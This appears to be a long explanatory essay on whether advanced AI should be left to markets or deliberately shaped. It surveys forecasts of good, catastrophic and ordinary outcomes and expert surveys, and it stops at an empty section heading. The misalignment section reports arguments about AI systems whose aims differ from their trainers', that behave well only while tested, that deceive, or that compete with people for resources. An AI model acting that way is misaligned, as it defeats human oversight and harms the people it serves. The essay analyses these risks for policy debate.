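# Laissez-faire or deliberate shaping of advanced AI: the arguments over good and bad outcomes

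## What laissez-faire and shaping mean, and why the forecast is a separate question

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems and the successors their makers expect to build. In late 2026 these systems are very large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They handle text, images, sound and video, write software, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. ChatGPT, the best-known product, handles more than two and a half billion queries a day, according to the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, a guide to the main disputes about AI.

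Some people favour laissez-faire, which lets inventors and markets determine how advanced AI develops. Others want researchers, companies, experts and governments to shape it deliberately, towards benefits and away from harms. Predicting whether AI will turn out well or badly doesn't settle the choice between these policies, because someone can expect a good outcome and still want to improve the odds, or expect a bad one and think that nothing will help.

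### Who builds advanced AI, and what steers it by default

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading AI systems. Universities used to drive the field. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen says this changed because only companies can afford the computing power to train a leading model, and because they pay researchers far more than universities do. About 71% of new AI PhDs now go into industry and 20% into academia, compared with a roughly even split in 2011.

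Private industry, not government, is the main funder of AI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes investment in AI as roughly comparable in size to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs for about $27 billion in today's money, and the programme that put people on the moon for about $318 billion. The US government paid for both of those projects. Funders have a large say in what engineers work on, so commercial interest sets the direction of AI unless something else intervenes. The same was true of cars and computer chips for most of their history.

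OpenAI's history suggests how strong that pull can be. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) recounts that the founders set up the organisation in 2015 so that researchers, not investors, would have the final say on how to deploy AI. The company now talks about AI's dangers while still accelerating its development.

Profit is often a decent guide, since it rewards firms for making things that people want enough to buy, but it has known gaps. One is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are left out of the price, such as the harm from a car's exhaust fumes. Another is public goods, such as a published method for checking that an AI system is safe. People can use a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not diminish it. Firms tend to supply too little of such goods because they cannot charge for them. A third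 is race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to be less cautious because a rival may build advanced AI first. The two sides dispute, among other things, how large these gaps are for AI.

### What laissez-faire is, and what it is not

Laissez-faire (French for "let do") began as an economic doctrine in eighteenth-century France. Applied to AI, it means letting developers, investors and customers determine the technology's pace and direction under general law, with no policy aimed at AI.

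The definition includes the words "under general law" because critics sometimes take laissez-faire to mean no law at all. The economist Jacob Viner complained in *The Intellectual History of Laissez Faire* (1960) that only its opponents had ever used the term that way. Its first systematic defenders, including Adam Smith, wanted government to keep the peace, enforce fair dealing between individuals, defend the country and provide essential public works that private enterprise was unlikely or unsuited to supply. Smith's definition of natural liberty, the subject of FEE's *Adam Smith's Concept of Justice* (2017), leaves each man free to pursue his own interests only "as long as he does not violate the laws of justice". On this view, someone who commits fraud with an AI system is still guilty of fraud, and a company whose product injures a customer can still be taken to court.

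The modern version relies on the same mechanisms. According to the Cosmos Institute, Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen want society to respond to specific harms as they appear, through tort law (the law of compensation for injury), standards bodies, disclosure rules and experiments by individual US states. Disclosure rules or state laws written for AI are policies aimed at AI, so this position is close to laissez-faire but not fully laissez-faire.

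Promoting an industry also differs from laissez-faire. The pillars of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan included "Accelerate AI Innovation" and "Build American AI Infrastructure", as Justen notes. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the goal of US policy as "dominance" in AI, with rapid development and export, and says the president was embracing some regulation by March 2026 in response to public worries. A government with such a policy may object to most rules on AI companies, but it has still chosen an industry and a goal for it. Smith objected to governments directing industry in this way. In a passage that Essential Scholars (2022) reproduces, he frees the ruler from any duty to direct private industry towards the uses that best suit society, arguing that no one could know enough to do it.

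Laissez-faire also differs from acceleration, the goal of making AI arrive sooner. Supporters of acceleration argue, in the words of Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, that "we owe it to future generations" to speed up AI research. Laissez-faire has no target speed. If investors lost faith in AI and progress slowed sharply, a consistent believer in laissez-faire would accept the result, while an accelerationist would have reason to seek a subsidy.

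### What shaping is, and how coordination differs from it

Shaping is deliberate effort, through research, funding, standards or law, to change which AI people build, when they build it, and how they use it. Regulation, meaning binding rules that a state enforces, is one of many kinds of shaping. The US government, for example, changed the development of computer chips mostly by buying them. In 1965 the Apollo and Minuteman programmes used more than 95% of all computer chips produced, and Cuéllar and colleagues credit that demand with giving a young industry the practice it needed to enter the commercial market.

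The economist John Maynard Keynes had this wider class in mind in *The End of Laissez-faire* (1926). He thought government should leave alone what individuals were already doing, even if government could do it slightly better, and take up "those things which at present are not done at all". He also thought the best body for the job often lay somewhere between the individual and the state, and gave universities as an example. Smith had allowed for the same idea, since his third duty of government was to maintain public works that no individual would ever find worth maintaining. The two traditions are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Much of the argument over AI is about how many useful things would go undone if nobody organised them.

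This is also why a person can want shaping and dislike regulation. Cuéllar and colleagues warn against both a laissez-faire attitude and government overregulation, and ask AI practitioners (the people who build and deploy the systems) to work for the common good. Shaping need not be cautious either, since a subsidy that makes AI arrive sooner also counts. It therefore makes little sense to be for or against shaping without saying which kind.

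Coordination means that several actors adjust their actions to one another's, by agreement or under a common rule. A charity that pays for AI research on a neglected disease is shaping AI without coordinating with anyone. Two rival companies that agree to run the same safety tests before each release are both shaping AI and coordinating. Coordination matters most where race dynamics are strong, because a company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead.

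A state can leave AI alone while researchers and donors work hard to steer it, and it is not obvious whether this counts as laissez-faire. The cleanest answer is to count organised private steering as shaping. The default outcome, meaning what would happen under laissez-faire, then excludes such efforts, which makes it possible to ask what they add.

### Two questions and four positions

A forecast of whether AI will turn out well doesn't settle whether anyone should direct it, because that depends on the effect of directing it. The project behind the Cuéllar paper says on its website, Shaping AI, that it aims to propose what AI's impact could be with directed effort, rather than to predict what it will be under laissez-faire. Doctors similarly distinguish a patient's prognosis from the effect of a drug, and a patient who will probably recover may still be right to take the drug.

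Since each question has two broad answers, there are four combinations, and all of them have had real adherents.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is optimistic about AI and does not want anyone to direct its development. He and his allies expect growth in AI to bring abundance, and they oppose regulating it. They also treat speed as a moral duty, which goes further than laissez-faire.

Cuéllar and colleagues are optimists who favor deliberate shaping, though they are more hopeful than confident. They call AI a double-edged sword but believe that focused effort can still "maximize the upsides of AI and minimize its downsides".

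Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a pessimist who favors a drastic form of shaping. He warns in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. He and Yudkowsky want a global treaty that enforces shutdowns.

Fatalists are harder to find, perhaps because people who think nothing can be done seldom campaign. The clearest case is the philosopher Nick Land, who led a small research group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. The group theorised that capitalism would keep revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpassed and eliminated humanity. Mark Fisher, another member, later described the group's outlook as a celebration of how little human agency mattered. People who want humanity to survive would call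 Land's forecast pessimistic, but he did not regard it as bad news. A milder fatalism is more common today, which holds that competition between companies and countries has already settled where AI is going.

People who decline to forecast can also disagree about policy. Ball and Cowen think AI's course over the next few years is nearly impossible to predict, and they take that as a reason to hold off on rules. Others accept the same uncertainty but conclude that governments should act early, because some mistakes would be irreversible.

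### Why "accelerationists" against "doomers" is a poor map

Popular accounts often reduce these positions to accelerationists, who want AI faster, and doomers, who fear that it will end in catastrophe. Each label ties a forecast to a policy, even though people given the same label can favour different policies. The guide from eNCA lists both Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, as doomers. Amodei's company builds some of the most advanced AI in the world, while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban and, according to the Cosmos Institute, is open to air strikes on data centres to enforce it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun appears among the boosters because he has dismissed warnings of existential danger as overblown, but that forecast does not settle what he would have governments do.

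Some writers count more camps. The eNCA guide itself adds a cautious middle of big technology companies. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counts three by separating people who worry about the far future from those who worry about today's chatbots and faked videos. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices, some of whom have little to say about superhuman machines. Justen describes a populist wing of Donald Trump's supporters who distrust technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious values; its best-known figure is Steve Bannon. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Jasmine Sun talked about "AI populists" who see the technology as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power, and who have mostly directed their anger at data centres.

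*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) takes a more useful approach by listing the separate questions on which people differ. These include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether power in AI companies is too concentrated, and how much control anyone has over where a technology goes. A person's answer to one question does not determine their answers to the others. The paper discusses a different supposed pair of camps, both in favour of deliberate shaping, with one concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and the other about human extinction. The two clashed in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems gathered over 30,000 signatures. Some critics, who were themselves working to reduce AI's harms to society, objected that the letter drew attention away from damage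 already under way.

Empirical work suggests the same. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and ran a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They identified three debates. Whether to slow down or speed up AI development was central to one, and the other two were about how developers should create AI and what sort of mind, if any, it has.

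Dividing people into two camps is a fair guide to who is allied with whom in Washington, though a bad guide to anyone's reasons. As the Cosmos Institute concedes, people's views on these questions tend to be correlated. Political funding also follows these divisions. Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that back lawmakers who favour AI growth, and Anthropic leads an effort to match them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an account sympathetic to those who warn about AI, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders are amplifying the claim that AI is best left unregulated, and that several politicians have taken it up.

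### When shaping is worth it

A small piece of arithmetic keeps the forecast and the policy apart. Suppose that AI can turn out in one of two ways, good or bad. Let pL be the chance of a good outcome under laissez-faire, and pS the chance with some particular programme of shaping. Let V be what is at stake, meaning how much better the good outcome is than the bad one. Let C be the cost of the programme, which includes the benefits that people lose through delay and the harm that officials or companies do if they abuse the power it gives them. Counting the bad outcome as zero, laissez-faire is worth pL × V on average and shaping is worth pS × V − C. Shaping is therefore the better choice when

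(pS − pL) × V > C

An optimist can have reason to shape AI when a pessimist does not. Suppose an optimist puts pL at 0.90 and thinks a modest programme would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.93. With V at 100 and C at 2, the gain is 0.03 × 100 = 3, which is more than C, so the optimist should shape. A pessimist who puts the chance at 0.30 with or without shaping expects no gain to offset C, and so should not shape.

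The writers disagree about the values of these terms. Soares puts pL near zero and believes a treaty would make pS much higher. Land thought pS and pL were equal. Ball and Cowen make no confident claim about pL. They argue that pS − pL is small because rules written now would rest on unreliable predictions, and that C is large because regulations are hard to undo. A badly designed law could even push pS below pL, in which case higher stakes would make the law more harmful.

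Nobody can measure these quantities directly, and people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Someone who cares most about extinction and someone who cares most about discrimination could agree on every fact and still give different numbers. The test also allows for only two outcomes, although more are possible.

The forecast still matters because it limits how much shaping could achieve. A chance cannot rise above 1, so the most that any programme can add is 1 − pL. With V at 100 and C at 2, someone who puts pL at 0.98 or higher should leave AI alone, because even a guarantee of success would add no more than 2 in value, which does not exceed C. If pL is 0.30, a programme could add up to 70 percentage points, and it would need to add more than two to be worthwhile.

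## Arguments that AI will turn out well, badly or ordinarily

Any estimate of pL, the chance of a good outcome under laissez-faire, depends on a forecast of what advanced AI would do to the world if nobody steered it. Optimists expect AI to speed up science and make people healthier and richer. Pessimists describe several separate ways it could lead to disaster. Others expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that take decades to arrive and harms that societies can correct along the way. Each forecast depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

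### The case for a good outcome

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses across the whole economy, raised living standards.
2. AI will do more than they did, because it speeds up research itself.
3. Competition and customer choice reward companies for making AI useful and safe.

The historical record of technology is good on average. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, as Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). But AI may differ from earlier machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that past inventions automated narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI increasingly handles both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply in the Knight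 First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that when automation makes a task cheap, people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. That has always happened so far, but no earlier machine competed for nearly all mental work, so we can't tell from the record whether it will happen again.

Amodei gives the most detailed account of how AI could multiply research. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even this system would not transform everything overnight, because research needs other things besides intelligence, and adding intelligence does not help when those are lacking. Experiments take time, data can be scarce, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly.

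In biology, though, Amodei thinks talent is the main shortage. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things. A few researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. If AI raised the rate tenfold, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would fit into 5 to 10 years. Amodei guesses that this could eliminate most cancer and extend the human lifespan to 150. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because animal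 experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error however clever the researcher is.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, let AI quickly scale up experiments on people, and they think this puts a hard limit on how fast we can gain new knowledge. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which had a large effect, in nine months. His timetable therefore depends on AI finding treatments with large, obvious effects, which is plausible but unproven.

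Amodei's evidence from science is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He calls it a proof of principle, though from a narrow tool in a narrow field. Success in mathematics would be another sign, since his definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems. If an AI system solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, that would be strong evidence that it could make discoveries. It would be weaker evidence about medicine, because the limits Amodei describes matter least in mathematics, where a proof requires no cell cultures or patients and a computer can check it.

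Self-driving cars are the best example for the claim that markets reward safety. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the connection is causal. But Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so competition succeeded here under rules written for driverless cars, which is not quite laissez-faire. Narayanan and Kapoor also give the counterexample of social media companies, which arguably neglected safety and suffered little for it, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

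Amodei is less hopeful about politics than about medicine. He describes 20% annual growth in poor countries as a dream scenario that would not happen by default, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. His essay sketches what could happen if everything goes right, so it supports a high estimate of the stakes more than a high estimate of pL.

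### Misalignment

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they see losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot directly choose a system's aims.
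2. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave as its trainers want while its aims differ from theirs.
3. More resources and less interference help with almost any open-ended aim, so such a system would come into conflict with people.
4. A system far more capable than people would win, and people would get no second try.

Few critics deny that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. The dispute is about what follows from that. Mind Matters (2025), which criticizes the book, takes "grown not crafted" to be the root of its whole argument. The book compares training with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar carries energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that have almost no energy.

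Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution would catch such failures early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. This argument works well for clumsy misalignment but poorly for a system that behaves well because it is being tested. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Their view depends on detection improving as fast as deception, and neither side can yet show whether it will.

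An AI system with strange aims also might not come into conflict with people. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued that a system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) cites this argument but shows how people could still lose out. If a system can always use more land and energy, people can lose both to it even if it isn't hostile. A system with modest aims, or one that stopped when it finished a task, would pose much less of a threat.

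Critics are most impatient with the claim that people would lose the conflict. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. If "superintelligent" means able to beat humanity at anything, humanity loses by definition, and the real question is whether anyone can build such a thing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people equipped with AI are far more capable than people without it. This added capability helps only if the AI they use is trustworthy.

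The idea that there is only one try predates the book. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist interviewed about the 2023 pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), contrasted AI with ordinary software, whose makers release it, see what goes wrong and revise it. The same idea makes the forecast hard to test. If the decisive failure appears only when a system is strong enough to win, good behaviour beforehand proves little. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to the book on these grounds. An untestable forecast can still be true, but it gives outsiders little reason to share the near-certainty of the book's title.

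Someone who thought each of the four steps 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all four at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is alarming, but well short of the certainty implied by "everyone dies". For the total to reach 95%, each step would have to be almost 99% likely.

### Misuse

The route through misuse requires no unusual aims on the part of any machine.

1. AI reduces the skill and labour needed for a serious cyberattack or biological attack.
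2. Attackers gain access to these abilities soon after the leading companies develop them.
3. Defences do not improve in time.

The writer Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers will spread quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. They also concede that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

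They disagree about defence. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools because defenders could run them on their own systems first. A biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that nobody can download, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they think the US government is bad at the routine, cooperative work that better defences would require. Their reassurance therefore applies only if the world invests heavily in defence, which they say will not happen automatically.

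### Concentration of power

AI could also do exactly what its owners want and still leave everyone else worse off.

1. A small group, such as a government or the owners of a leading company, controls very capable AI.
2. AI does the work for which rulers have always needed other people, including soldiers, police and officials.
3. The group can then ignore everyone else, and nobody has the means to remove it.

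Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Automated forces would remove that check, and automated surveillance could help the state prevent protests from forming.

Rivals catch up quickly, so perhaps no group will have the best AI to itself, but this would do more to protect countries from each other than to protect citizens from their own government. A ruler who wants to suppress dissent needs better AI than the dissidents have, and it matters little whether a foreign company has something better still. It is more reassuring that armies change slowly and that officers might see what was coming, but Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis offers no support for this because it excludes military AI.

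Amodei hopes AI will instead help people to resist. Uncensored AI could give dissidents expert advice on organising, and a coalition of democracies with the best AI could set the terms for everyone else. He does not think victory is assured, and the coalition would hold extraordinary power. In a later, gloomier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it deeply unclear whether existing institutions are mature enough for what is coming.

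### Gradual disempowerment

The last route is a long series of sensible decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation this way even if no human or AI intends harm.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI.
3. As that dependence weakens, so does the pressure to serve people.
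4. Losses of influence in one area cause losses in others.
5. Eventually people can no longer recover the influence they have lost.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. For over a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and companies would mainly make what those owners wanted.

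Governments have a similar reason to look after their citizens, since they need taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies with today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their people. Such a state might still hold elections, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise the politicians and run government offices, and voters would find it harder to change anything. AI systems could also come to produce and select most of what people read and watch, and ideas might then spread even if they were of no use to people.

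In the milder outcome, people become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In the severe one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

People might not give up this influence so easily. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues in reply that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated this argument. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them, so redistribution fixes the economic problem but makes the political one worse. This objection is strong but not decisive, because pensioners also live partly on transfers and politicians are especially reluctant to offend them. However, pensioners belong to a society that still needs most of its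 members to work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader sociological objection that the theory includes every feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out those that would slow it down. People who lose their livelihoods organise, as did the Luddites who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Countries' institutions also differ so much that a single worldwide slide is unlikely. These points weaken the claim that disempowerment would be smooth and global, but they give less reason to think resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and striking workers have leverage only while their employers need them.

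The process could also begin well before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, and their members hand over their judgement to the AI, important work could drift from human values while humans are still nominally doing it. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* describes a crude version already present in customer service, where automated systems permit a few standard transactions and offer no way to request an exception.

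The case for a bad outcome depends almost entirely on whether people's loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans delegate decisions all the time and keep ways of taking them back. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect some loss of influence, but their argument that people could never regain it is weaker.

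### What would remain if researchers solved misalignment

If researchers found a way to make every AI system do exactly what its developers or users intended, this would close off the route that Yudkowsky and Soares describe but leave the other three open.

AI that follows its users' instructions would also follow an attacker's. Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this has limits, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud. Obedient AI could also make it easier to concentrate power, because a perfectly obedient AI army would never refuse an order. Gradual disempowerment would continue too, since the economy could need people less and less even if each system followed its instructions faithfully.

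A more ambitious alignment, in which AI systems cared about humanity in general and not only about their users' wishes, would help more, but Mohseni finds that it might not last. If AI systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than generous ones, the generous ones' share shrinks unless someone reliably penalises the others, for example by retiring them or taking business elsewhere.

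### The case for an ordinary outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor reject predictions of both utopia and catastrophe. They call AI a "normal" technology, by which they mean one as important as electricity.

1. AI changes the world only as people adopt it, and adoption takes decades.
2. In most tasks that matter, AI will not greatly outperform people who have AI to help them.
3. People will keep control, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business and regulators can fill the gaps.

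They model AI adoption on electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, factories gained little from electric motors because owners had not yet redesigned buildings and jobs around them. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. An AI tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

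The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, along with five other claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The evidence on speed is mixed, though the ordinary forecast has held up well for adoption by institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures showing that generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. But trying a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a firm, and they note that economic growth was still average and American unemployment still below 5% when they replied to Thompson. Driverless cars also fit the slower pattern, taking more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could scale up each round of driving and learning.

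Fast growth in AI's abilities would not by itself refute the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tests with clear answers are a bad guide to practical usefulness. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than the skills that legal work requires. They also argue that their case holds however fast the underlying methods improve. According to O'Reilly, they extend this even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

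They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. To their credit, this prediction can be tested. If they are right, AI systems should level off at about the accuracy of human teams. If AI clearly outperforms those teams, that will cast doubt on the wider claim about human ability. They also predicted that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which is harder to test ethically.

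These arguments depend most on whether people can keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to do this without having a person approve every decision, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. Companies have a reason to supervise it well, because they don't want products that misbehave, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm that insists on close supervision will lose to one that hands over more decisions. Both pressures exist, and which is stronger will probably depend on how quickly and visibly companies lose money from bad supervision.

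Gradual effects would not prove that AI will turn out ordinarily. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a slow start does not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they describe a median outcome and decline to say what comes after it. The forecast of an ordinary outcome covers a few decades, and some of the forecasts of disaster are about what happens later.

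### Where the forecasts part

The ordinary forecast expects AI to spread more slowly than most of the others do. If it spreads over decades, governments can learn from small failures, and the century of medical progress that Amodei expects within ten years will take much longer. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm, and that people answer the first largely from their general views about how technology develops. Better benchmark scores may therefore change few minds. Some dangers also depend less on speed than others. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI spread as slowly as electricity did, and attackers can use AI before hospitals adopt it.

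A second dispute is about whether people can reverse their errors. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples all involve recoverable errors. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers and the markets carried on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failure that leaves nobody alive to learn from it. The other routes to a bad outcome fall between these. A society can recover from a terrible cyberattack, though its victims may not, and it might not be able to remove a government with an automated army. Someone who thinks nearly all errors are reversible can accept a low standard of caution, but if even a few are permanent, successes elsewhere can't make up for them.

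The remaining dispute, over whether human bargaining power lasts, is the easiest to state precisely. Mohseni models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce with no human help. Let h be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and m the share that keeps human workers and institutions running. If people receive a share x, an AI that cares nothing for them produces in proportion to 1 − x with their help, and θ without it. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ. People gain only if x is greater than h, and they can go on helping only if x is at least m. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only when

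θ < 1 − max(h, m)

Suppose m is a fifth and AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to match their old standard of living. A deal is then possible until AI can produce 75% of its full output alone. After that, people without some other leverage over the AI depend on its goodwill. Once the AI needs no help, people could get the same terms by threat only if they could destroy more than a quarter of its potential output, and any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as output grows. Even below the threshold, a good deal isn't guaranteed, because bargaining assures each side only of what it would have if talks failed, and for people that could be less than they had before AI.

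The result depends on the assumption that θ keeps rising, which Mohseni defends but does not derive. New kinds of human work might keep appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could still find well-paid jobs if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and its owners would save it for the most valuable uses. Smith allows for an exception if owners can turn energy into more computing power, because they could then profit from outbidding people for that energy.

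The model also applies to AI without aims of its own. If AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it, and the same inequality describes what everyone else can expect from them. Most people still have something that employers and governments need. If that changed, labour's share of national income would be one of the first places to show it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking that share alongside the share of major decisions that companies leave to AI.

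## What surveys, forecasts and measured effects show

Experts have estimated the chances of good and bad outcomes from AI, some older predictions can now be checked, and researchers have begun to measure AI's effects on work and safety. So far, AI's abilities have grown faster than almost everyone expected, but its effects on the economy as a whole have stayed small.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

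AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is the best-known survey of the field. The group invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports that their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

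When the survey question was about occupations instead of tasks, the forecast date was 2116, which is 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. The gap seems to come from the wording of the questions.

The median answer to the most quoted question, how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", was 5%. Other respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The answers are therefore rough impressions, and the difference between 5% and 10% is not a sound basis for policy.

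A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. If 49 researchers out of 100 said 0%, two said 5% and 49 said 50%, the median would be 5%, just as it would if all 100 said 5%. The actual answers were skewed, with a mean about three times the median. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

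Some researchers object to the survey itself. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. If many others declined for the same reason, the sample over-represents worried researchers. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people in the same group can have very different attitudes to risk. A team at University College London approached over 4,000 researchers with a different survey, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that for the most part researchers are not concerned about that threat.

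More than half of the researchers questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. People can favour a slowdown without expecting a catastrophe. Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 early signatories of the 2023 pause letter and found that most did not foresee the apocalypse it warned about. One signatory, a computer scientist, disagreed with almost every line of the letter.

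### The forecasting panel of 2025 and 2026

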